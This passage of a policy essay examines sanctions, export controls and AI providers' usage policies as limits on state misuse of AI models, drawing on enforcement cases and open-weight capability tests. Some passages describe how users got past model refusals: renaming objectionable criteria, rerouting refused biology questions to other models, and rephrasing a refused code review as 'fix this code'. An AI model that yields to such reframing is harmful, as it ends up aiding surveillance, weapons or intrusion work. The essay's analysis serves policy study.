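| Unlisted Russian regional ministry | Forbidden | Generally allowed, within the limits on IT and cloud services |
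| Unlisted private company in Moscow | Forbidden | Generally allowed, within the same limits |
| Private individual in Moscow | Allowed | Generally allowed if unlisted |
| Cypriot subsidiary of a Moscow company | Allowed unless it benefits the parent | Generally allowed unless listed bodies own half or more |
| Iranian ministry | Outside this ban | Paid service forbidden |
| Student in Tehran | Outside this ban | Depends on a general licence |

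A general licence allows a class of transactions without anyone having to apply. In September 2022, a week after Mahsa Amini's death in custody set off protests across Iran, OFAC widened its licence for internet communication there. General License D-2 covers services such as messaging, social media, video conferencing, online learning and automated translation, along with the cloud services that support them. It excludes paid services that the provider knows, or has reason to know, are for the Iranian government.

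Whether the D-2 licence covers a language model depends on what the model is for. A translation tool built on one easily fits the text, but a general assistant that also writes software is harder to describe as a communication service. A cautious provider will block all of Iran, as Anthropic does, because it gains little from serving the country and risks a penalty if it has misread the licence.

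### Whether a model's answers are "informational materials"

The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, limits sanctions in a way that could matter a great deal for AI. It bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate trade in "information or informational materials", whatever their format. Its examples include publications, films, photographs and news feeds. Lawmakers wanted Americans to be able to exchange books and ideas even with people in countries under embargo.

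AI answers arguably count as informational materials, because an answer is text, an image or code, which the user reads much as they would read a book. In 2020 two federal judges issued preliminary rulings against restrictions on TikTok partly because the app carried informational materials, even though its users were constantly making new videos.

OFAC's regulations, however, protect only material that is "fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place, and a model writes its answer after the customer asks. On this view, a subscription is closer to hiring a consultant than to buying a book. In 2011 a federal appeals court accepted OFAC's reading when it upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had supplied software and technical help to Iran. But the court was deferring to the agency, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that required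 such deference. The words "fully created" appear in the regulations, not in the statute, so a provider could now ask a court to interpret the statute independently.

OFAC still seems to have the better argument for most of what state users have asked models to do. When Claude spends weeks building a surveillance tool to an Iranian unit's specifications, it is doing custom engineering, not publishing, even though the result is text. The case is less clear for a student in Tehran who asks for an explanation of a published article. A ruling that all model output is exempt would help the student, but it would also weaken sanctions against the security services, apart from some exceptions for terrorism, weapons proliferation and espionage.

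The amendment gives much less help against export controls because, as an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out, it limits IEEPA and not the Commerce Department's rules. This weakens Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June 2026 order, since the suit invoked the amendment against Commerce. According to the essay, sanctions powers would have been an "even shakier" basis for the order, partly because OFAC has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

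### A contractor with a false name

Suppose the GRU hires a Russian programmer who lives in Tbilisi. Neither he nor Georgia is under sanctions. He signs up for an AI service as a freelance translator, with a false name, a Georgian phone number and a Georgian bank card, and uses the model to write phishing emails for the agency.

If the programmer chooses Mistral, the company indirectly provides an AI service to the Russian government, which Article 5n forbids. But Article 10 of the same regulation protects a company that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaching the rules. Article 5n does not specify how providers must check their customers, so Mistral would probably be protected if its ordinary checks found nothing. It would lose that protection if it ignored regular logins from Moscow or documents that named the programmer's military unit.

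A provider that learns a sanctioned state is using its service and continues to supply it could face prosecution, because an EU directive of 2024 requires member states to make intentional sanctions breaches a crime. The directive also lets them exempt services worth less than €10,000. Legislators chose that threshold with trade and money in mind, and it suits AI badly because a user could do considerable damage while paying far less. One consultant with a single subscription seems to have built Mali's surveillance platform.

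If someone uses OpenAI on behalf of a listed agency, the company is providing a service for that agency's benefit. Civil liability under American sanctions is strict, so OFAC can fine the company even if it did not know who the customer was. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years.

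In practice, OFAC adjusts civil penalties according to whether the company screened names and locations, noticed warning signs and reported the breach itself. Screening would not catch the programmer in Tbilisi, because his false name is not on any list and his address is lawful. His prompts are the best evidence of whom he works for. American law therefore gives providers a reason to look at how customers use the model, but strict liability may also make them nervous about recording what they find. OFAC partly offsets that fear by reducing penalties for companies that report their own breaches.

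### Enforcement so far

No government is publicly known to have penalised an AI provider for serving a sanctioned customer. The United States has announced no penalty since Anthropic disclosed that two Iranian security units used Claude. OFAC would have little reason to penalise Anthropic as a warning to others, because the units hid their location and the company closed their accounts, but the case still illustrates how rarely strict liability leads to a fine.

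In 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay more than $3 million to the U.S. Treasury and Commerce departments over software and services that had reached sanctioned customers, many of them in Russia and Crimea. Microsoft had sold through resellers and often lacked accurate information about the final customer. AI providers that sell models through resellers are exposed to the same problem.

No government is publicly known to have sanctioned anyone specifically for using a foreign company's hosted model. In the nearest case, OFAC listed the Center for Geopolitical Expertise on 31 December 2024, accusing the Moscow organisation of spreading disinformation about the American election for the GRU. The legal ground was election interference. OFAC said the group made false material with generative AI on its own server so that foreign hosting companies could not block it. A ban on hosted services would therefore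 have done little to stop the group.

The EU ban is about a year old, and prosecutors often take longer than that to bring a sanctions case. Even if the ban were working, its effects would be hard to detect, because a Russian ministry that gave up on Mistral and bought a Russian or Chinese model would not announce it.

### The cost to ordinary residents

The best argument for a broad ban is that a narrow one is easy to evade. A Russian ministry that cannot subscribe in its own name can ask a state-owned company to do it, and much military work takes place in private firms. According to Meduza, more than half of the new names in the EU's 22nd package had ties to ballistic missile production. This suggests that a list of every company that might pass an AI service to the armed forces would be long. Banning all Russian organisations removes the need for such a list. It also serves the EU's aim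 of holding back Russia's technological development in general, which goes beyond stopping espionage.

The sanctions harm organisations with no part in the war, such as a private clinic in Novosibirsk that wants to transcribe consultations. Even a Russian human rights group needs its European provider to obtain permission from a national authority, and that permission is valid in only one member state. Few companies will do that paperwork to sell an inexpensive subscription to a small charity. The Commission says EU law does not allow general authorisations for a whole sector, unlike the American and British systems.

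The EU leaves private individuals in Russia free to subscribe, which avoids the worst effect of a countrywide embargo. It also gives GRU officers an obvious cover, since they can pose as private individuals without pretending to live abroad. The exemption still seems worthwhile, because under a full embargo an officer willing to lie could just as easily claim to live in Prague, while a teacher in Moscow might obey the rule and lose the service.

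American sanctions on Iran strike a worse balance for hosted models. The law forbids the security services to subscribe and leaves it unclear whether students and journalists may, so providers block them all. The security units got around Anthropic's block. Ordinary Iranians can use the same methods, but they risk losing their accounts. OFAC could reduce the harm to ordinary Iranians without helping the state by adding general-purpose AI assistants to the list in General License D-2 and keeping the exclusion for paid government use. Providers would still have to decide whether to open their services in Iran, and they would need a way to tell a student from an officer posing as one.

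## The view that providers should set and enforce the limits

People who favour private limits want the company that runs a model to decide what customers may do with it, look for those who break the rules and cut them off. Their case builds on the fact that the company can usually see what customers ask the model to do. This gives it a better chance of distinguishing a student in Tehran from an officer posing as one, which is impossible with a sanctions list.

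Anthropic points out that a social media company usually finds an influence operation once the posts are circulating, whereas an AI provider may see the operator choosing targets and writing the material. A provider may also see weapons being developed. Governments, UN panels and outside investigators have traditionally reconstructed weapons programmes from recovered hardware, but the group in northern Yemen wrote its guidance software with Anthropic's Claude. However, a provider may not notice such evidence early. The group was still using Claude after it had test-fired its rocket.

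A provider can also act within hours. It can close an account without a licence decision, sanctions listing or UN consensus, and its software can block a request before the model answers. A full investigation takes longer; the one into GTG-1002 took ten days.

Private rules can also forbid what the law allows. International law generally allows a foreign intelligence service to copy a ministry's email, and American export rules might let a company knowingly sell a subscription to Russia's SVR. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans breaking into computer systems without the owner's authorisation, and the company does not serve Russia at all. The policy also bans fake personas and fake media outlets, which international law barely restricts unless they amount to coercion. Because these rules apply to every user, Anthropic can close an account without first proving that a state was behind it.

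OpenAI claims less authority, arguing in its principles for national security partnerships that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. It admits that the company "is not elected". OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. On this version of the view, providers set limits because somebody must until legislators act.

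### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's policy is the most detailed of the American ones. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, leave more to interpretation, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is more general still. The table compares the rules for customers with no special agreement.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No tracking people without their consent, and no building tools for it | No monitoring or profiling people through their private information without authorisation | No tracking or monitoring people without their consent |
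| Cyber operations | No unauthorised access, malware or search for flaws in other people's systems | No malicious or abusive cyber activity | No phishing or malware |
| Weapons | No design, development or testing, including targeting software | No development, procurement or use | General ban on dangerous or illegal activity |
| Countries | Supported countries only, with a further rule on ownership | Listed countries only | Listed countries only for Gemini's programming interface |

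The wording on tracking comes from an earlier version of Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*. Google simplified the text in December 2024, but said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite added no new policies and did not change enforcement.

The differences matter in a case like Mali's. The consultant who built Lakana 360 may never have looked at anyone's call records, but Anthropic's ban extends to people who build or improve surveillance systems for others. OpenAI could also bar the work, because its terms forbid "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes" without its approval. It would need to establish only that it had not approved the work, not that the surveillance was wrong. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* required approval for national security and intelligence but did not mention law enforcement,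 so the new text also covers ordinary police forces.

Rules this broad also prohibit some lawful policing. Anthropic's terms forbid monitoring people without their consent in law enforcement investigations. A French detective with a judge's permission to follow a suspect online would break these terms just as a Chinese cyber police unit does, unless the French police had negotiated different ones.

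Providers revise these rules often. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* added a section on cyberattacks in August 2025, a few months after the company's first report on misuse. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) explains how the surveillance rules apply to AI agents. The latest revision took effect on 12 November 2026 and added provisions on weapons development, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the terms.

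In February 2025, Google also dropped a pledge not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that goes beyond international norms, according to *Google erases promise not to use AI technology for weapons or surveillance*, a news report citing CNN. The pledge concerned what Google would build, so dropping it does not allow a customer to design a missile with Gemini, but it does make it easier for Google to supply armed forces.

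Microsoft writes its own rules for the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud. In May 2024 it barred American police from using the service for facial recognition, and it barred police everywhere from using it for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings. Its code of conduct also prohibits supporting active malware campaigns and persistently tracking people without their valid consent. When OpenAI tightened its block on China in July 2024, Microsoft said that eligible customers there could still use the models through data centres outside the country. A Chinese company that OpenAI turned away might have reached the same model through Microsoft.

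The Chinese developer DeepSeek prohibited military use in the licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024. A month later it published R1 under a standard open-source licence with no such restriction. For hosted services, Chinese rules from 2023 require providers that serve the public in mainland China to act against users who break the law, to keep records and to report those users to the authorities. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. DeepSeek could enforce its terms against a foreign spy, but private limits work only if the provider can also refuse its own government, which DeepSeek could hardly do.

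### Excluded countries and owners

By September 2025, Anthropic already barred customers in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it supports its programming interface and may block accounts used elsewhere. The list includes Afghanistan but not Belarus, so whether a country is listed doesn't reliably show how its government treats people.

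A Chinese company can get around a rule about location by opening an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore bars organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported country, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. A Singapore firm that is 60 per cent owned by a Shenzhen company loses access even if none of its staff has ever worked for a government.

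Anthropic's main reason is that the laws of their home country may force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also has a partly commercial concern, that these companies could copy its models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that no American AI company had limited sales to China on this basis before. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that the rule could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions, which suggests that Anthropic was willing to lose revenue to enforce it.

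### Exceptions for government customers

Anthropic can agree to different terms with a government customer if it judges that the contract and other safeguards are adequate. The December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies. The bans on disinformation, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations still apply. Anthropic considers the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to the company, and how much independent and democratic oversight it faces.

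Those criteria do not restrict the exception to American agencies. A Danish intelligence service could apply, and its parliamentary oversight would count in its favour. But Anthropic does not name any foreign government that has received an exception, so it is unclear whether foreign agencies can get one in practice.

OpenAI is more explicit about which countries it prefers. It gives the United States a "distinctive role" as its home jurisdiction and expects to prioritise key American allies and partners. It also considers democratic governance, human rights and oversight, so an alliance alone is not enough. It acknowledges that some important allies do not fit a democratic framework, and says strategic alignment may matter in those cases but should not decide the outcome.

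In July 2026 OpenAI named the foreign governments to which it had given trusted access for cyber defence the month before: Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, along with European Union institutions. It has a separate partnership with the United Kingdom on cyber defence and testing. Cyber defence includes work such as looking for weaknesses in hospital networks. These arrangements do not show that OpenAI has approved intelligence work by the same governments, such as analysing intercepted calls.

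An approved customer can do things that the general terms forbid. OpenAI does not rule out offensive military operations or help with targeting, provided that people keep appropriate judgement over the use of force. It refuses to support "mass domestic surveillance", which it defines as surveillance of a government's own population or others within its jurisdiction. That definition leaves out people abroad, so an ally that monitored a neighbouring country's population would not break this rule, although it might break OpenAI's broader human rights requirements.

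Contractual limits on a government are also hard to enforce. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that American law on surveillance and autonomous weapons has wide loopholes and that the department can rewrite many of its own rules. OpenAI disputes that later changes to department policy would weaken the agreement. A contract with a foreign ministry could raise the same problem under laws the provider knows less well.

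### How enforcement works

Detection mostly starts with software. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs trained to recognise prohibited requests, and also looks for signs of resale or logins from blocked countries. It can then demand proof of identity and ban accounts whose users don't provide it. Google combines automated systems with human review, according to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Leads also come from outside, as when a tip from OpenAI to Anthropic about a repeat offender led to an investigation of political posts in Kenya.

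Investigators next try to find the other accounts behind the activity and the people who run them. They compare technical traces, documents and stated job titles with public information. When Anthropic investigated the contractor who wrote briefings on Chinese dissidents, it found a second group of accounts through shared infrastructure. Evidence of this kind may or may not persuade people outside the company.

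Anthropic's terms let it warn a user, slow or limit the service, or suspend or terminate access even if it only suspects a violation. It usually bans every account it can link to a serious operation, then adds detection rules in case the user returns. A ban can therefore affect accounts that played no part in the violation. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to the Russian drone developers, and eight had been used only for ordinary freelance jobs.

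Warning the people at risk is the least settled part of the process. Anthropic notified organisations affected by GTG-1002, but for surveillance cases it promises only to share intelligence with industry partners and authorities where appropriate. It does not mention warning the ten Chinese citizens whom the police academy student's report named for "control". A warning might have put them in more danger, and the authorities who would normally protect them were making the list. Still, a provider that holds such a list needs a rule for deciding whether to tell anyone on it, and Anthropic's usage policy has none.

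Providers publish their findings last, if at all. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered operations the company had stopped as early as December 2025, so a target that received no private warning could have waited nine months to learn that it had been targeted. The company attaches indicators of compromise to many cases, which other organisations can use to check their systems. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions in its biological cases because it did not claim that the scientists meant harm.

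### The study of 832 banned accounts

The best numbers on enforcement come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June. The researchers analysed 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

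Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. A user who writes working malware can therefore score highly even if there is no known victim. The score ranks accounts by how much attention they deserve and does not estimate the chance that an attack will succeed.

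Most of the 832 users wanted help preparing for an attack, and 574 (69 per cent) used the model to develop tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group, and lateral movement was the best sign of a high-risk user of any technique.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk, with a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score. The number of techniques was not much better. GTG-1002, a Chinese group, scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more. The group stood out because its software let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another. A provider looking for state hackers therefore has to follow what the model does over a whole operation.

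The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. The sample contains only users whom Anthropic caught and could describe well, so it cannot show how many attackers there are. It also does not separate state hackers from criminals, so the rise may have little to do with states.

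### How well refusals worked

A model can refuse a request before any investigator sees it. In the state cases, refusals worked best when the user openly asked for something harmful, such as covert interrogation or a smear campaign against a politician, and much less well when requests looked like ordinary programming, translation or office work. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the cases involving Chinese police and state security. In the Yemeni case, they blocked many but not all requests.

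Some users got around the model's objections by changing how they described the work. The Russian operator in Bangui had Claude score radio staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral names and continued. Other requests showed little sign of a problem. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find Chinese and Hong Kong intermediaries for European goods, probably for government and defence customers. Each request for a quotation looked like normal business, and only the briefings the manager wrote for a superior revealed the intent to evade trade controls.

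Newer safeguards seem to do better in the areas they were designed for. A researcher in an unsupported country who was planning risky work on bird flu could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger models blocked the requests. Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in the September report involved the company's Fable or Mythos models, but Fable 5 was available for only part of the period.

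No provider has published a refusal rate for state users. The nearest figure is Anthropic's count for one Iranian malware developer. A refusal also doesn't necessarily stop a user who can switch to another model. The operator of the platform for life scientists rewrote its software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

### Objections and replies

A customer who loses an account has little recourse. OpenAI and Anthropic accept appeals, but each company judges its own decisions. OpenAI says its rulings on government customers will build up "case law", but it plans to share those precedents within the company, so a ministry that is refused may not know how OpenAI treated a similar one. Supporters can reply that a banned user loses a subscription, not their liberty, and can use another provider. That reply is fair for a consultant with one account but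 weak for a public body that has built a service on the model. An independent panel that heard such appeals and published its reasons would be a better answer.

The treatment of nationality is harder to defend. Anthropic banned one scientist for evading its regional block while using Claude to study venom. The stated aim was to find new painkillers and antidepressants. The research could also have helped someone design a paralysing agent, but under the country rule Anthropic did not have to decide which use was more likely. Providers answer that they cannot wait for each company or laboratory to be caught, because the state can compel any of them to help at any time. But American law can also force companies to hand over foreigners' data, so a German ministry could make the same argument against Anthropic.

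Providers sometimes act against users from friendlier countries. Anthropic banned the user it linked to UAE officials, and in June 2026 it closed an account linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor that was profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit in 2025. But an American or allied agency with an approved contract is not breaking the rules when it does intelligence work, so that work will not normally appear in a report on misuse, and readers cannot tell from the published cases whether providers judge similar conduct alike.

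To catch spies, providers must search logs that also contain the work of journalists, lawyers and foreign civil servants. They can limit the intrusion by having software screen the traffic and letting staff read only what it flags, but foreign governments have reason to be uneasy about what happens to the flagged material. Anthropic writes that "researchers inadvertently disclose secrets that contain valuable defensive information", and that providers will increasingly see threats that governments cannot. It presents this as an argument for sharing what it learns, but a foreign defence ministry could see it as a reason never to type anything sensitive into Claude.

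Finally, providers benefit commercially from reporting on foreign spies. Such reports advertise a company's security team and suggest that its models are powerful enough to be worth stealing. They can also damage competitors, as Anthropic's accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot may do. Commercial motives do not make the findings false, and Anthropic also publishes embarrassing ones, including that Claude helped draw up a list of citizens to control and built most of a national surveillance system. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, as saying that authoritarian states are already using AI for repression. The published cases support him, but outsiders cannot inspect the cases that the company leaves out.

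## The case against relying on denial of access

Licences, sanctions and account bans all work by denying users access to a model. Critics of relying on them argue that determined states find another way to do the work, and that people who obey the rules lose a service they depend on. Most do not want providers to serve known spies, but they doubt that denial can be the main limit on what states do with AI.

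Critics complain that denying access barely hinders hostile agencies and that it harms lawful users. These complaints are in tension, because if a hostile agency can easily replace Claude with a model it downloads, so can a ministry in Paris, and losing Claude should hardly matter to either. The critics therefore need to explain why the lawful user suffers more, and they have a fairly good explanation. The ministry builds a service around an account in its own name and loses it the day an order to cut off access arrives, whereas the agency's officers already work through false accounts and expect to lose them.

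### What continued after the bans

A ban ends the provider's help but leaves the user with whatever they have already made. Mali's intelligence service kept its surveillance platform because the platform ran on local models. The group in northern Yemen had already built an offline toolkit for its weapons work, and one of the Iranian units was already using its browser extension before Anthropic closed the accounts. When customers use a model for engineering, as all three did with Claude, much of the work is done by the time the provider has enough evidence to act against them.

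Bans should do more damage to work that needs a model every day, such as that of the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, whose agents kept rebuilding its malware, and the Chinese unit that uses an AI assistant to investigate religious groups. Closing the accounts stops that work until the user finds a replacement, which may not take long. The operator of the platform for life scientists was back within days, and others return through foreign phone numbers, front companies or resellers. When ChatGPT refused a user's request to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the campaign went ahead with other tools.

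A hacking group that loses access to a model also has less to rebuild than it would have had in 2025. Anthropic reports that GTG-1002's method, which used software to run a model through an attack one stage at a time, has spread to every type of attacker it investigated. Publicly available programs now do much of what that group's custom software did, so a banned group may need to replace only the model.

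### Open-weight substitutes

The quality of the replacement depends largely on open-weight models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026, shortly before the company published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of task.

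The first test, ExploitBench, required the model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. It contains 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had previously been the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. But Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

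The second task was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

The simulated network was an easy target. Nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, the designers had deliberately built a route through it, and the model started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself. Their overall estimate of its cyber ability is also less certain than their estimates for other models, because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

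For a state user, Kimi K3 was probably a closer substitute for the American models than the scores suggest. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. A spy with an ordinary subscription faces those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

A separate test by the security company Irregular supports the same conclusion. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models but solved nothing in the company's hardest set.

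AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, puts the best open-weight models it had tested 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The American testers at CAISI broadly agree. Their *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model's cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

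Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports, and it published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that Kimi performed about as well as Mythos 5, one of the models in the June order, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Closed models have also improved since June, so AISI thinks the gap has broadly held.

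This result supports the critics' case more than any of the July figures. In June the US government restricted Mythos 5 to keep it from foreign military intelligence. Five months later, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that does about as well on these tests. Even if the order had stayed in force and nobody had evaded it, it would have delayed access to this level of performance by roughly five months.

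### What denial still achieves

Defenders of denial reply that it keeps the best models away from hostile actors, makes operations more expensive and produces intelligence. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The claim about the best models is the most convincing. A state limited to open-weight models is several months behind the best ones. Chinese officials could use Kimi, DeepSeek or Qwen without breaking anyone's rules, but some opened forbidden accounts with Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests they found the American models better or easier to use. Most of those cases predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the preference may not last.

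A few months can matter if defenders use them well. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which organisations with access to the best closed models can find and repair their own weaknesses. Critics reply that governments are wasting it. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restriction works only in the very short term and draws money and attention away from patching. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027. This is a criticism of the budget more than of the restriction, since a government could restrict access and fund patching at the same time, but the delay does little good if nobody uses it.

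Denial does not seem to raise the price of the model itself. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra cost is for hardware and staff. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI processors to run Kimi K3. A defence ministry can afford that, but a municipal police unit perhaps cannot. An agency without the hardware can subscribe to Moonshot's hosted service instead, but a Chinese company would then see its prompts. No provider has published a comparison of what an agency produced before and after a ban, so the size of the burden is largely guesswork.

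Providers do gain intelligence about state operations, but only while the user is on their service. OpenAI learned about China's "cyber special operations" because someone asked ChatGPT to polish the status reports. Anthropic could identify GTG-20006's targets because the group did its planning through Claude. A ban ends this visibility, and if the user then moves to a downloaded model, nobody outside the agency can see how it is used.

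Providers therefore face a tradeoff: leaving an account open may reveal more victims, but it also lets the operation continue with the provider's help. With GTG-1002, Anthropic closed accounts while it was still mapping the campaign, which seems a reasonable compromise. A provider that blocks an account at registration doesn't get this information about the victims or the campaign.

### How allies saw the June order

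The second complaint is that denying access also harms users who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June to comply with the US order, companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access too.

French politicians reacted quickly. Benjamin Haddad, the minister for Europe, wrote that Europe could not settle for being "an open market dependent on technologies designed, funded, and controlled elsewhere". Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister who is running for president, said that a nation which relies on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Rennolds, 2026) collects these statements and similar ones from Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, Jordan Bardella on the far right, and two former British ministers. Haddad was the only one of them in government.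 Opposition politicians and candidates had a strong incentive to make the episode sound alarming, and several used it to call for more money for domestic companies.

Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, published a more careful analysis. *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the withdrawal as the arrival of a "kill switch" that Europeans had long discussed in theory. It notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services since Washington sanctioned him in 2025. The council also warns that a popular remedy, putting the data centre in France, would not stop the US government from having an American service switched off, though it might give Paris some leverage in negotiations.

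At the G7 summit in Evian, which began on 15 June, President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that such models can be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He argued to Washington that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was milder. She praised US efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, and said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best ones. The mood may have been worse in private. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset".

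At a dinner on the first evening, representatives of several allied countries asked Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, about a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Macron expected progress within weeks. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, but the organisations Anthropic said it could serve again were American.

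Few allied public services can have come to depend on Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, only three days before the order. The loss of Mythos was probably more serious. Before the order, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including health, power and water bodies, access to Mythos so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). They were using the model for defence, the purpose that supporters of restriction most want to protect.

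Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA argues that the order harmed defenders more than attackers. She relies partly on Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the research paper behind the dispute. The researchers had planted flaws in open-source code. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, so they asked it to "fix this code" instead. Moussouris concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity, because defenders need a model that will fix flawed code. Anthropic chose her as the reviewer, and attackers can also use a list of repairs to find the holes in any copy that nobody has updated. Still, if the technique involved nothing more, it is hard to see how a model that refused such requests could be useful to defenders.

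The order's lasting effect abroad was to show what Washington could do. In *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), the European AI Forum, an industry group, demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty. The Decoder reported that European researchers also called the episode a warning but disagreed sharply about the remedy.

### Guarantees, local models and shared computers

Woodward and Rogoyski offer the most developed plan for states in this position. They first rule out the remedy most of the politicians wanted, which was for a country to train its own leading models. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power for advanced AI, and another country would have to spend billions of dollars trying to match models that keep improving. Britain's best public AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single training cluster at a leading company draws 25 to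 35 times as much.

Woodward and Rogoyski first propose that dependent states negotiate, alone or in groups, for continued access, much as they do for energy supplies. An agreement would include published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if the supplier state breaks the agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski think dependent states have more to bargain with than they realise. For example, the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that make advanced chips, and American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

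The next step is to be able to run models domestically. A country could build enough computing capacity to handle sensitive government work for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapt an open-weight model to its own language for a few million more. Critical organisations would use two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, keep an open-weight model in reserve, and regularly practise switching. If another order like June's arrived, they would carry on with a weaker model.

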